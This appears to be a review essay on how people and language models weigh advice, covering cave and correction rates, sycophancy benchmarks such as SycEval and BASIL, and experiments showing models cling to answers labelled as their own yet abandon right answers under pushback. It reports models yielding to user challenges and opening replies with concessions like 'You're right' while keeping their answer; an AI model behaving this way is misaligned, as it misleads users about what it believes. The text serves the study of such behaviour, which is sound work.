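A mean weight can be accurate without describing how any one person responds to advice. In the bean experiment, about 20 per cent of answers showed no real movement towards the advice, 33 per cent moved practically all the way or further, and 47 per cent stopped somewhere between. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three advice-taking studies and found the same three groups, in which people ignore the advice, adopt it or compromise.

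Each invented group below has ten judges and a mean weight of 0.30, which is at the top of the usual range for people. The last column gives the variance of the judges' final estimates, assuming that judge and advisor are equally accurate, that their errors are independent with a variance of 1 each, and that the judges cannot tell who is closer to the truth.

| Group | Ignore (weight 0) | Compromise | Adopt (weight 1) | Mean weight | Variance of final estimates |
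|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 judges | 2 judges, at 0.5 | 2 judges | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | none | 10 judges, at 0.3 | none | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| C | 7 judges | none | 3 judges | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Nobody in group A is within 0.2 of the mean. Group B loses little by underweighting the advice, since the best possible variance is 0.50, while group C gains nothing from hearing it. An adviser should tell group B to move a bit further toward the advice, but should persuade the six people in group A who ignored it to consider it at all.

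Himmelstein and Budescu estimate the three behaviours separately with what they call a dual-hurdle model. It treats each answer as the result of two stages. In the first, the judge ignores the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, with probabilities

ignore = exp(s₁) / [1 + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

adopt = exp(s₂) / [1 + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

and the remaining probability goes to compromise. The scores s₁ and s₂ depend on features of the trial, such as the advisor's competence or how far away the advice is. For group A, s₁ would be 1.10 and s₂ would be 0, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Only a judge who compromises reaches the second stage, where the weight follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. Its mean, 0.5 for group A, and its spread can also depend on the features of the trial.

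The separation changes the interpretation of some published findings. Studies had reported that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed one of these studies and found that people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright, but those who compromised did not move further towards it. In the data from Schultze and colleagues, the low average weight on advice close to participants' own estimates came mostly from participants who ignored it.

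The model needs more data than a mean does, and it can't handle weights below 0 or above 1, so the researcher still has to drop or clip those. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as low effort and the second as high effort, but the weights alone cannot show this, because a judge may think hard about the advice and then keep the first estimate.

### Cave rate and correction rate

When no compromise between answers is possible, researchers usually count how often answers change. The cave rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after a challenge. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a challenge or new evidence.

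Both rates are needed, because good judgement shows up only as a gap between them. A model that never changes an answer has a perfect cave rate of 0, but its correction rate is also 0. If a model agrees with every user, both rates are 100%, since it accepts every right answer the user supplies and abandons its own correct answer whenever the user supplies a wrong one.

A gap between the cave rate and the correction rate can mislead, because the two rates come from different questions. A model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so it may drop a larger share of them without learning anything from the challenge. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 200 questions with two options each. It is 90 per cent confident on half of them and gets 90 right, and it guesses on the other half and gets 50 right. When challenged, it keeps every confident answer and reverses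 every guess. It has abandoned 50 of its 140 right answers, a cave rate of 36 per cent, and repaired 50 of its 60 wrong ones, a correction rate of 83 per cent, but it still has 140 right answers out of 200. A fair comparison needs right and wrong answers that the model held with similar confidence.

The number of answer options also affects the correction rate. Any change from a right answer gives a wrong one, but a change from a wrong answer may give another wrong one. If a model switched at random among four options, its correction rate would be only a third of its cave rate. Experimenters should therefore also report changes from one wrong answer to another.

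Researchers who study people's use of AI advice need the same two measures. On law-school reasoning questions, Bo and colleagues recorded how often people followed advice that was better than their own answer and how often they rejected advice that was not. Highlighting the model's uncertain words made people reject bad advice more often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. Only a plain reminder to verify the answer significantly improved the balance between the two, and it did not do so on the bean estimates.

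*SycEval* is the best-known test that counts both harmful and helpful changes in models' answers. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put mathematical and medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then rebutted the answers. They used four kinds of rebuttal, in increasing strength: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and an invented citation. They call a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", and count both as sycophancy. Progressive changes occurred in 43.5 per cent of cases and regressive changes in 14.7 per cent, for a total of about 58 per cent.

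These percentages are shares of all 15,345 responses, so they are not correction and cave rates. To convert them, a reader would need to know how many first answers were wrong. If 60 per cent were wrong, the correction rate would be 73 per cent and the cave rate 37 per cent. If 80 per cent were wrong, the correction rate would be 54 per cent and the cave rate 73 per cent, and the models would look much worse. The rebuttal also offered the right answer whenever a model was wrong, so a model that agreed with every rebuttal would have made every possible progressive change.

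*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, objects that SycEval gives the same label to yielding under pressure and accepting a valid correction. It adds that grading only the answer misses failures that don't change the answer, such as unwarranted praise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval to track sycophancy through the stages of training and concentrates on regressive changes, the harmful kind. Counting only those changes doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained to ignore every rebuttal, even a valid one, would get a perfect score.

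### Room to reply

Pushback can appear to help or harm a model's answers depending on how much the model may write before its final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested three small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and a fourth, OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model first chose one of four options without reasoning. Lee then had the user say "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model write a reply of limited length, and read its final choice from the probabilities it gave to the four option letters.

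With replies limited to 96 tokens, the Qwen3 model with four billion parameters lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. This loss could be chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −3.3 to +0.6. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model gained 5.7 points on the same questions (95 per cent interval +2.9 to +8.5). The longer limit raised its correction rate from 12.3 to 43.2 per cent and its cave rate from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the longer limit raised its correction rate from 21.3 to 49.6 per cent and left its cave rate at 3.6 per cent. The main effect of the shorter limit was therefore to make the measured correction rate too low.

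Severely limiting the length of a model's reply can hide the effect of pressure. OLMo-2 never changed its choice when it had to answer at once, but with room for a full reply on MMLU, it abandoned 19.7 per cent of its right answers. It also opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", often while keeping its answer, so a grader who looked only at the opening would have greatly overstated how often it changed its answer.

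These gains do not show that the challenge itself was useful. The first answers involved no reasoning and the second ones did, so the models might have improved just as much if Lee had asked them to think the question through. A control with the same room to write but no challenge would settle this. The tests also used a single wording of the challenge and models of at most eight billion parameters. Larger models that reason before their first answer may gain less from reconsidering it.

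### When pushback helps on balance

The two rates and the model's initial accuracy together determine whether pushback raises or lowers accuracy. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the cave rate. After the challenge, the model gains (1 − a)c from repaired answers and loses ak from abandoned ones, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak = c − a(c + k)

This is positive when

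a < c / (c + k)

On ARC-Challenge with full replies, Qwen3 corrected 49.6 per cent of its wrong answers after pushback (c) and abandoned 3.6 per cent of its right ones (k). Its break-even accuracy is therefore 49.6 / (49.6 + 3.6), or 93.2 per cent. It started below that, at 85.9 per cent, so pushback should help. Correcting 49.6 per cent of the 14.1 per cent that were wrong adds 7.0 points, and abandoning 3.6 per cent of the 85.9 per cent that were right removes 3.1. The net gain is 3.9 points, as Lee measured. On the same questions, OLMo-2 started at 76.6 per cent, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2 per cent, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though a fall that small could be due to chance.

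The rule is an identity, so it holds for any set of results. It does not predict results on other questions, because both rates may change with the difficulty of the questions and the wording of the challenge. If the Qwen3 model kept the same two rates on an easier test where it started at 95 per cent, pushback would lower its score by about 0.9 points. The same habit can therefore look harmful on easier questions and helpful on harder ones.

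In real use, the relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the answers that users challenge. Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time, and users challenge 20 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Then only 90.5 per cent of the challenged answers are right. This is below the break-even point of 93.2 per cent, so pushback would help these users, even though it would lower the model's score on a test that challenges every answer.

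### Scoring a model against its own probabilities

Cave and correction rates can only be measured on questions with an answer key, and many questions people ask a model don't have one. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whether a model's revised belief follows from the other probabilities it gives. The paper uses three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether an action is acceptable in a given country.

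Suppose the model reads part of a negotiation and has to say how likely a deal is. The experimenter asks it for its prior probability of a deal, the probability of some piece of evidence, and the probability of a deal given that evidence. The evidence might be that both sides are willing to compromise. The experimenter also asks how likely this evidence would be if a deal were coming, and how likely if it were not. If the model answers 0.4 for the prior and 0.6 and 0.3 for the last two, Bayes' rule gives

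(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.57

If a model states a probability of 0.65 after seeing the evidence, it has moved too far by its own standards. Atwell and colleagues average such differences over many questions using the root mean squared error.

They then ask for the same probability twice more, once after a named third party predicts a deal and once after the user does. If the model answers 0.70 for the third party and 0.75 for the user, they attribute the extra movement to sycophancy. They measure it as the difference in the logarithm of the odds, here 0.25. This comparison improves on asking only about the user, because anybody's opinion may be some evidence. When they asked for probabilities directly, every model moved further for the user than for the third party. The extra movement was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.07, and 1.16 for the smallest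 Llama model, which multiplies them by 3.2. For GPT-4o mini, most of the movement came from hearing any opinion at all.

However, the benchmark of 0.57 doesn't account for the opinions. If the user tends to be right about negotiations, the probability of a deal should rise when the user predicts one, but the method counts that rise as error. Comparing the user with a third party doesn't fully solve this, because a user who took part in the negotiation may know more about it than a stranger identified only by a first name.

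The results also depend on how the experimenters ask. In one version, they asked each model how many times out of ten it would say the outcome was true. For GPT-4o mini without any opinions, this raised the average error from 0.20 to 0.42. It is unclear which set of answers, if either, represents the model's beliefs.

Sycophancy can even improve a model's score. Suppose the model had moved only to 0.45 after the evidence, and the user's opinion pushed it to 0.55. The error would shrink from 0.12 to 0.02, though the model would still have underrated the evidence and overrated the user. Atwell and colleagues found that error fell in this way for models that had moved too little. They also found that error rose when a model had already moved too far and the user pushed it further, but this follows from the arithmetic.

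Finally, a model could be consistent but inaccurate: if it started from an absurd prior and updated it perfectly, its error would be zero. BASIL can show that a model treats a user's opinion differently from a stranger's, but when a question has a known answer, the experimenter should also check the model's answer against it.

### Judging by support or by outcome

Shapira and colleagues want revisions judged by how well they were supported at the time, partly because the model never sees the answer key. Judging it by outcomes holds it responsible for information it could not have used.

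The case for measuring outcomes is that users want correct answers, and experimenters can count those without dispute. An experimenter who judges a revision unwarranted could be wrong, since experts may disagree about how much support a message gives, and the right response also depends on how confident the model was beforehand.

The two standards give different results more often on single answers than over many. Suppose a judge with a confidence of 0.8 and a source with a reliability of 0.7 disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers. The judge should keep its answer every time, and will be right on about 63. Scored by outcome, each of the other 37 is a failure to accept a good correction, although the judge weighed the advice properly. Over all 100 questions, however, keeping the answer scores about 63 and switching scores about 37, so the better policy also has the better outcomes.

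Accuracy is a fair standard for a whole set of revisions only if the sources are right as often as the prompt claims. In some of their tests, Shapira and colleagues told the model how often a source had been right before, but the source always endorsed a wrong answer. This is a good way to measure how much stated reliability moves a model, but the share of wrong answers adopted shouldn't be read as an error rate, because following a source with an excellent record may have been the sensible choice. A single revision is therefore better judged by whether the evidence the model had supported it.

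### Controls for a sound test

A test of how a model weighs corrections should include these controls:

- Challenge both right and wrong first answers, and report the cave rate, the correction rate, the initial accuracy and the number of questions behind each.
- Measure the model's confidence before the challenge, and compare right and wrong answers that it held with similar confidence.
- Use both good and bad corrections from the same kind of source. If the prompt states the source's reliability, make the source right that often.
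- Ask some questions a second time without any challenge, with the same room to reason. This shows how many answers change anyway.
- Let the model finish its reply, report how many replies hit the limit, and grade the final answer instead of the opening apology.
- Choose wrong suggestions that are plausible. Shapira and colleagues used another model to find the most tempting wrong option.
- Vary the wording, and when two sources disagree, swap which answer each one supports. Otherwise an effect of the answer may look like an effect of the source.
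- Hide the model's first answer in some trials, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having already committed to an answer.
- Compare a model before and after an intervention where possible. Two different models may respond differently to the same correction because one was more confident to begin with.
- For numerical answers, spread the advice over many distances, set the rules for excluding trials in advance, and report how many answers ignored, adopted or compromised with the advice as well as the mean.

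## Why people usually give advice too little weight

When people revise an estimate after hearing someone else's, they usually stay closer to their original estimate than the other person's accuracy justifies. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and it occurs in many kinds of task. *Social information use and social information waste*, a review of research on five experimental tasks, counted 45 studies in which people made too little use of information from others and four in which they made too much. Researchers agree less about the cause, and some argue that discounting is a sensible habit that only looks like a mistake in the laboratory.

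### The size of the discount

For years the usual summary was that judges move 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards advice. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a higher average weight of 0.39 (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 0.42). Part of the difference probably comes from the mix of experiments, since some used expert advisors and some asked questions with no definite answer, such as how good a service is. When judges had no information about how good the advisor was, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with an objective answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. The true average may also be a little below 0.39, because a check for publication bias suggested that about eight studies with low weights were missing.

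The narrow interval is a poor guide to the result of any single experiment. Even without sampling error, the results that Bailey and colleagues pooled would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so most would fall between 0.07 and 0.71.

Only the advisor's description clearly affected how much weight judges gave the advice, after adjustment for other differences between studies. Judges moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested a good one. The gap between the first two figures is doubtful, because it was significant in one analysis but the paper's discussion treats them as equal. The judges' age, their gender and the individualism of their country made no detectable difference.

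Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with a weight of 0.5, which is the right benchmark only if the judge and the advisor are equally accurate. That is a fair assumption when the advisor is another participant chosen at random, so a weight of 0.37 is too low for a neutral advisor. Giving the advice too little weight reduces accuracy less if the judge and the advisor share many of their errors.

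Good advisors should get a weight above 0.5. An expert with half the judge's error variance should get 0.67, and the average of four independent people who are each as accurate as the judge should get 0.8. The weight of 0.48 that people give good advisors may therefore be further below the best weight than the 0.37 they give neutral ones. The weight they give poor advisors may be about right, since the best weight for an advisor with twice the judge's variance is 0.33.

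A steady weight of 0.39 on equally good advisors would cost very little accuracy, but people do not apply the average weight steadily.

### Choosing one estimate or combining the two

Soll and Larrick found that participants chose one of the two estimates outright in nearly half of trials and averaged them in about a fifth. In the rest, they gave the estimates unequal weights.

When people choose between their own estimate and an adviser's instead of combining the two, they usually keep their own. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports that across Soll and Larrick's experiments and three later studies, people rejected the advice completely in 25 to 60 per cent of trials and adopted it completely in only 2 to 13 per cent.

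*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied the dual-hurdle model, which distinguishes ignoring advice, adopting it and compromising, to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. This is compatible with Soll and Larrick's result, because the model counts any weight between 0 and 1 as a compromise, including an exact average. But people and studies differed widely, and in some studies judges ignored advice more often than they compromised.

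### High stakes and other countries

Most of these experiments offered students small rewards for answering questions in private. The Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1") has nearly the same format but much larger prizes. A contestant estimates something unusual, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins the round by coming closer to the truth than the average viewer answering through an app. The contestant can ask for another estimate three times in each show, once from family or friends, once from celebrities in the studio and once from viewers in their home town.

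Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed 49 contestants who took advice on 147 estimates. The contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 0.64, so on average they did not discount it. They rejected the advice completely in only 12 per cent of cases and adopted it completely in 22 per cent.

The money may not be the reason. In the final round, contestants played for an average of 46,490 kroner, about a month's salary in Norway, and those with more at stake gave advice no more weight than those with less. However, with only 39 final rounds to compare, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The contestants had also asked for the advice, and the person who gave it was usually standing in front of them on national television.

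It is hard to say whether 0.58 was too much weight. Contestants and advisors erred in the same direction in 117 of the 147 cases, so the advice rarely cancelled an error. The average error would have been 22 per cent of the answer scale if contestants had ignored all the advice or adopted all of it, and 21 per cent if they had averaged it with their own answers.

Comparing how much advice people take in different countries is difficult because a question can be harder in one country than in another. In an earlier study, Japanese students took more advice than French students, but some of the questions were about Western history, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died. Schultze and Chen avoided this problem with a task in which judges estimate a region's annual rainfall from several equally precise measurements. A simulated advisor reports the average of a separate set of measurements and how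 many there were. The best weight on the advice is then the advisor's share of all the measurements.

The students and the advisor each had three or six measurements, and equally many over the whole task. The 149 German students gave the advice an average weight of 0.37, and the 142 Chinese students gave it 0.44. The Chinese students more often averaged the advice with their own estimate, while the most common response among the Germans was to ignore it. Doubling the advisor's measurements from three to six should have raised the weight by 17 percentage points, but it raised it by only nine among the Germans and five among the Chinese. Two student samples cannot show what is typical of either country, but they do show that discounting advice is not confined to the West.

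### Why people favour their own estimate

One explanation is that people do not understand why averaging works. Many assume that the average of two estimates is only as accurate as a typical estimate, so they try to pick the better one. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) tested whether this misunderstanding is enough to explain why people give advice too little weight. Participants often ignored another person's estimate when revising their own, but they averaged when combining estimates from other people, even though the feedback on past accuracy was identical.

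People can therefore average estimates when they have no estimate of their own to defend. A poor understanding of averaging may still explain why judges so often choose one estimate instead of combining them, but it does not explain why they favor their own. If they were picking whichever estimate looked better, they should pick an equally good advisor's about as often as their own.

Yaniv attributes this to judges knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. For example, a student who guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 remembers something of how they reached that year, but sees only a number from advisor K. In support, Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, cite findings that people rely on advice more when they say they know little about the subject and when the task is hard. But both findings would also appear if judges were just less confident in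 those cases.

The rainfall task weakens this explanation because the judge knows what kind of information the advisor has and how much of it. In Schultze and Chen's first study, with 83 German students, the average weight on advice was only 0.44 when the judge and advisor had the same number of measurements.

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by secretly swapping one of each person's own estimates with someone else's. They asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their answers again beside answers from "another participant". On one question the labels were swapped, so a person who had answered 65 would see 76 as their own earlier answer and 65 as the other participant's.

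If people favour their own estimate because they remember the reasons for it, they should have moved most of the way back to 65. Those who did not notice the swap gave their real answer an average weight of only 0.39, which would take them from 76 to about 72. They favoured a number they had never chosen because it was labelled as theirs. On the ordinary questions they gave the advice a weight of 0.23, so their real answer did have some extra influence. This may have been only because it was familiar, since they had entered it a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment, Trouche and colleagues made both numbers familiar by taking the false "own" answer from the person's answer for a different country. The weight on the person's real answer then fell to 0.26.

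People could still have invented reasons for the false answer on the spot. To test this, Trouche and colleagues asked another 50 people to respond as quickly as possible, and the discount was no smaller. But they still took 5.4 seconds on average, instead of 6.3, which is plenty of time to think of a reason. The analyses also exclude everyone who reported noticing a swap, between 16 and 32 per cent of each sample. Those who remained had forgotten their own number, so they probably never had strong reasons for it. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about opinions people have thought through.

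Judges might also discount advice because they think they are better than the advisor. According to Trouche and colleagues, Soll and Mannes asked judges to rate their own ability and the advisor's, and found that judges overrated themselves, but accounting for this did not remove the discount. The game show offers some evidence that this belief plays a smaller role. Contestants gave advice less weight after winning more of the earlier rounds without help, but this effect was barely significant and disappeared when Løhre and Halkjelsvik compared different contestants.

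Anchoring may also explain why people give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes it as staying too close to the initial estimate, which leads people to think too little about the advice and adjust too little. An experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, fits this account. Participants used other people's opinions to estimate the calories in foods, and those who could not form their own opinion first weighted the others' opinions with little bias. This shows that having a prior opinion matters, but not whether it matters because people start from that number or because the opinion is their own.

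An experiment by Harvey and Harries, which Trouche and colleagues summarise, helps separate the two. Judges combined forecasts from four advisors. One was either the judge's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the experimenters labelled it truthfully or falsely. Judges gave as much weight to a stranger's forecast labelled as their own as to a forecast that really was their own. Anchoring on an earlier number cannot explain this, because the judges had never produced the stranger's number.

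Each of these explanations may account for part of the discount, but the label experiments suggest that people also give extra weight to an estimate simply because they believe it is theirs.

### When people give advice too much weight

Judges rely on advice more when a task is hard. Gino and Moore, whom Hütter and Ache cite, found that people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. Judges seem to notice their own difficulty with a hard question but overlook that the advisor is usually less accurate on it too. If both error variances quadruple, the best weight for the advice does not change.

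People also give advice more weight when they have paid for it. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* notes that Gino attributed this to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they have already spent influence a decision. A high price can be a sign of a good advisor, but having paid for an estimate does not make it more accurate.

The rainfall task shows that people give some weight even to useless advice. In some trials of the first study, the advisor had no measurements and picked a number between 1 and 5,000 at random. Participants knew this, yet they moved their estimates 8 per cent of the way towards that number. At that rate, a judge with a sound estimate of 1,000 millimetres who heard a random 4,000 would answer 1,240.

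| Measurements in the rainfall task | Best weight on advice | Average weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has some, advisor has none | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both have the same number | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Judge has none, advisor has some | 1 | 0.89 |

The same people gave useless advice too much weight and useful advice too little, partly because they did not use the full range of weights. Using a narrower range would still leave the average in the middle row at 0.50, so the shortfall there is better evidence that they favoured their own judgements. The figure of 0.89 probably exaggerates the discount in the last row, because Schultze and Chen counted weights above 1 as 1.

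### Whether discounting is a mistake

A participant who gives an honest, equally accurate advisor a weight of 0.3 earns less than they could. But people bring habits from outside the laboratory, where advice can be dishonest or careless. Trouche and colleagues argue that distrust is a reasonable default because other people's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. On their account, listeners give less weight to a claim that conflicts with their beliefs unless they have reason to trust the speaker or hear a good argument.

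Jaquiery used computer simulations to test whether such a default could evolve. Each population had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 60 estimates in its lifetime. An agent's initial estimate was the true value plus a random error. It then combined this with another agent's estimate, giving its own a fixed weight that it had inherited.

Agents with smaller total errors were more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherited the weight their parents gave to their own estimates, with a 1 per cent chance of a small random change, but the offspring's accuracy was random. The populations started with a weight of 0.45 and evolved for 100 generations. When advice was honest and as accurate as the agents' own estimates, the weight settled at 0.5 in longer runs, as the theory predicts.

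In one scenario, advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the true value. Jaquiery reports that doing this 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of the time was enough to raise the average weight agents gave their own estimates to 0.7 to 0.8, the range usually found in people.

It makes sense that misleading advice raises the best weight on one's own estimate, but the size of this effect is hard to reconcile with the formula for that weight. Suppose honest estimates have a variance of 1 and a misleading answer misses by about 4. If 0.9 per cent of advice were misleading, the variance of all advice would rise only to 1.14, and the best weight on one's own estimate only from 0.50 to 0.53. The formula is only a guide here, because the agents differ in ability and the simulation penalises absolute errors instead of squared ones. Even so, a weight of 0.75 would seem to require about one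 piece of advice in ten to be misleading.

In another scenario, every advisor was honest, but the advice was noisier than the agent's own estimate. An advisor who is not affected by the result may, for example, take less care or explain the estimate badly. Jaquiery found that when advice was about 30 per cent noisier, agents gave their own estimates a weight of 0.7 to 0.8. The formula gives 0.63, and the wide differences in ability between agents may explain why the weights were higher.

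In the last scenario, all agents were honest and equally able but could express confidence differently. They had to decide whether a value was above or below 50, and some exaggerated how far from 50 they thought it was. Suppose an agent's own estimate is 1.2 below 50 and the advisor's is 1.0 above. The correct average is just below 50. If the advisor exaggerates the 1.0 to 1.5 and the agent takes it literally, the average is above 50. If the agent then gives its own estimate a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, its answer is below 50 again. The simulated populations again evolved to favour their own estimates.

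These simulations show that discounting advice can be useful, but they don't show that people evolved to do it for these reasons. The simulated agents could not learn who was reliable, received no feedback and never considered whether a piece of advice was plausible. A fixed discount is a good policy for an agent with those limitations, but people can do better. Jaquiery cites another result from Soll and Mannes, who asked participants to estimate how many points basketball teams scored per game. Participants gave more weight to advisors who were more accurate than themselves, though still less than they gave to their own estimates.

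The agents also always compromised, whereas people often reject advice completely. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether suspicion could explain such rejections. Participants dated historical events by placing a marker on a timeline, saw an advisor's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and then answered again. They were told that one advisor would give the best advice possible and that another might sometimes try to mislead them. In fact, the advisors were equally accurate and neither tried to mislead anyone.

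The 17 people in the analysis gave an average weight of 0.60 to advice they rated honest and 0.18 to advice they rated deceptive. Even when they rated advice honest, they gave it more weight if it came from the trusted advisor (0.67) than if it came from the suspect one (0.48). In a follow-up with 46 people, each piece of advice came from a new member of a trusted or suspect group. Participants gave advice they rated honest a weight of 0.55 if it came from the trusted group and 0.44 if it came from the suspect group, but the evidence for that difference fell just short of Jaquiery's own threshold. They gave advice they rated deceptive a weight of only 0.06, so suspicion seems to work largely by making people reject particular pieces of advice.

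The experiments confirm that people give an advisor less weight after a warning, but they don't show that fear of deception causes the ordinary discount, which appears without any warning. The samples were small, and the task was hard enough to encourage people to take advice. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers missed by 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, so the best weight was roughly 0.85. Participants gave even the trusted advisor only 0.67. Neither of Jaquiery's two experiments on confidence showed that people trust an advisor more once they are familiar with how that advisor expresses confidence. Jaquiery suspects that the design caused this, but the main evidence that people discount advice because they may misread confidence is still the simulation.

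Discounting is harder to defend in the rainfall task. Participants knew that the advisor was a simulation, how it behaved and how many measurements it had, so they had little reason to suspect dishonesty, carelessness or exaggeration, yet they still discounted its advice. In the second study, the German students gave the advice a weight of 0.38 when both parties had equal information, which is hardly more than people give an unknown advisor. This was an error, because participants had the information they needed to do better. It was an error even if the expectation is too deep to change during one experiment, as Jaquiery would argue, and even if the habit serves people well elsewhere.

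### Which reasons could apply to a language model

All three of Jaquiery's reasons for caution can apply to a model. Some users want a false answer, and someone may have planted one in a document. Many users know less than the model about the question they are asking. Users also mean different things by words such as "certain", and a model has no record of how often a new user is right when they say it.

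These reasons justify discounting advice only in proportion to the risk of being misled. A model that helps employees search their own company's records probably receives few deliberate lies, while one that reads anonymous web pages may receive many. A developer can measure how often each kind of source is right and train or instruct the model accordingly. Jaquiery's agents had to give every advisor the same weight because they could not tell them apart, but a model can often tell whether a claim comes from a stranger or a calculator, and can sometimes check the claim.

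A user who corrects a chatbot's answer about their own medicine or tax return will suffer if the correction is wrong. This gives them a reason to be careful, though it does not make them an expert. The argument that advisors take less care because they do not bear the consequences therefore mostly fails when the advice is a user's correction to a model.

If a model wrote down its reasoning and the user sent only an answer, the model may have better access to its own reasons than to the user's. It should then compare its reasoning with whatever the user provided. If the model answered without writing any reasoning, it may have little to inspect beyond the user's claim, and an explanation it produces afterwards may not describe how it reached its answer.

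People may believe they are superior to others partly because they want to think well of themselves. A model can be overconfident without wanting this, and it will then give good corrections too little weight even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

Neither people nor models have good reason to prefer an estimate just because it is their own. Once a judge has accounted for how accurate its answers usually are, the fact that it gave an answer doesn't make that answer more likely to be true. Researchers can test a model for this preference by attributing its first answer to someone else.

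## Why models cling to a first answer and then drop it when challenged

Kumaran and colleagues ran that test along with several others. They found that models do favour an answer because it is their own, but that the same models give far too much weight to advice that contradicts them. This explains why a model can seem stubborn in one conversation and give in too easily in the next.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

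The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question offered the true latitude and a wrong one 50 per cent higher or lower, and the model chose correctly about three quarters of the time. Kumaran and colleagues recorded its choice and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two options. They then asked each question again in a conversation that included advice from the fictitious second model.

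The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out, and the prompt stated the advisor's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Gemma could see its first answer in half the conversations but not in the other half. Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people remember it. Trouche and colleagues came close by swapping labels, but only with people who didn't notice the swap.

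Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When it received opposing advice, it changed its answer in 85.0 per cent of trials with the first answer hidden and 39.2 per cent with it visible. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

The trials with a hidden answer and no advice provide a baseline, because they give the model no reason to change its answer. The overall averages imply that Gemma still changed about 12 per cent of its answers in these trials, through random sampling and small differences between the prompts. Its confidence hardly moved, ending on average within 0.001 of where Bayes' rule would put it. When Gemma could see its answer, its confidence ended 0.21 too high. For example, it would be 91 per cent sure when it should have been 70 per cent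 sure, although seeing its own answer gives it no information beyond what it could work out from the question.

### Is it attachment or copying?

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it, without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers in 74.5 per cent of trials and its own right answers in 8.8 per cent, so its final answer depended on the question. It still kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time, though in some of those trials the advice was also wrong.

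Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the conversation than to knowledge stored during training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts needed to check the answer were in the conversation too. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when that answer was visible (17.2 per cent of trials) as when it was hidden (33.2 per cent).

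The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. An ideal observer would give more weight to another model's answer than to seeing its own again, because the other model's answer is at least some new evidence.

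The label can also work against a model's current answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new session, they let each model answer correctly and then showed it one of its own arguments. The models abandoned 48.7 per cent of their right answers when the argument was anonymous and 55.7 per cent when the prompt said that they had written it earlier. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave up nearly everything anyway, to 18.7 for the smallest Qwen model. Some increase is reasonable, because a model that apparently argued for a different answer last time has a reason to doubt itself. (It had no way of knowing that the researchers had ordered it to.)

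### The overreaction to opposing advice

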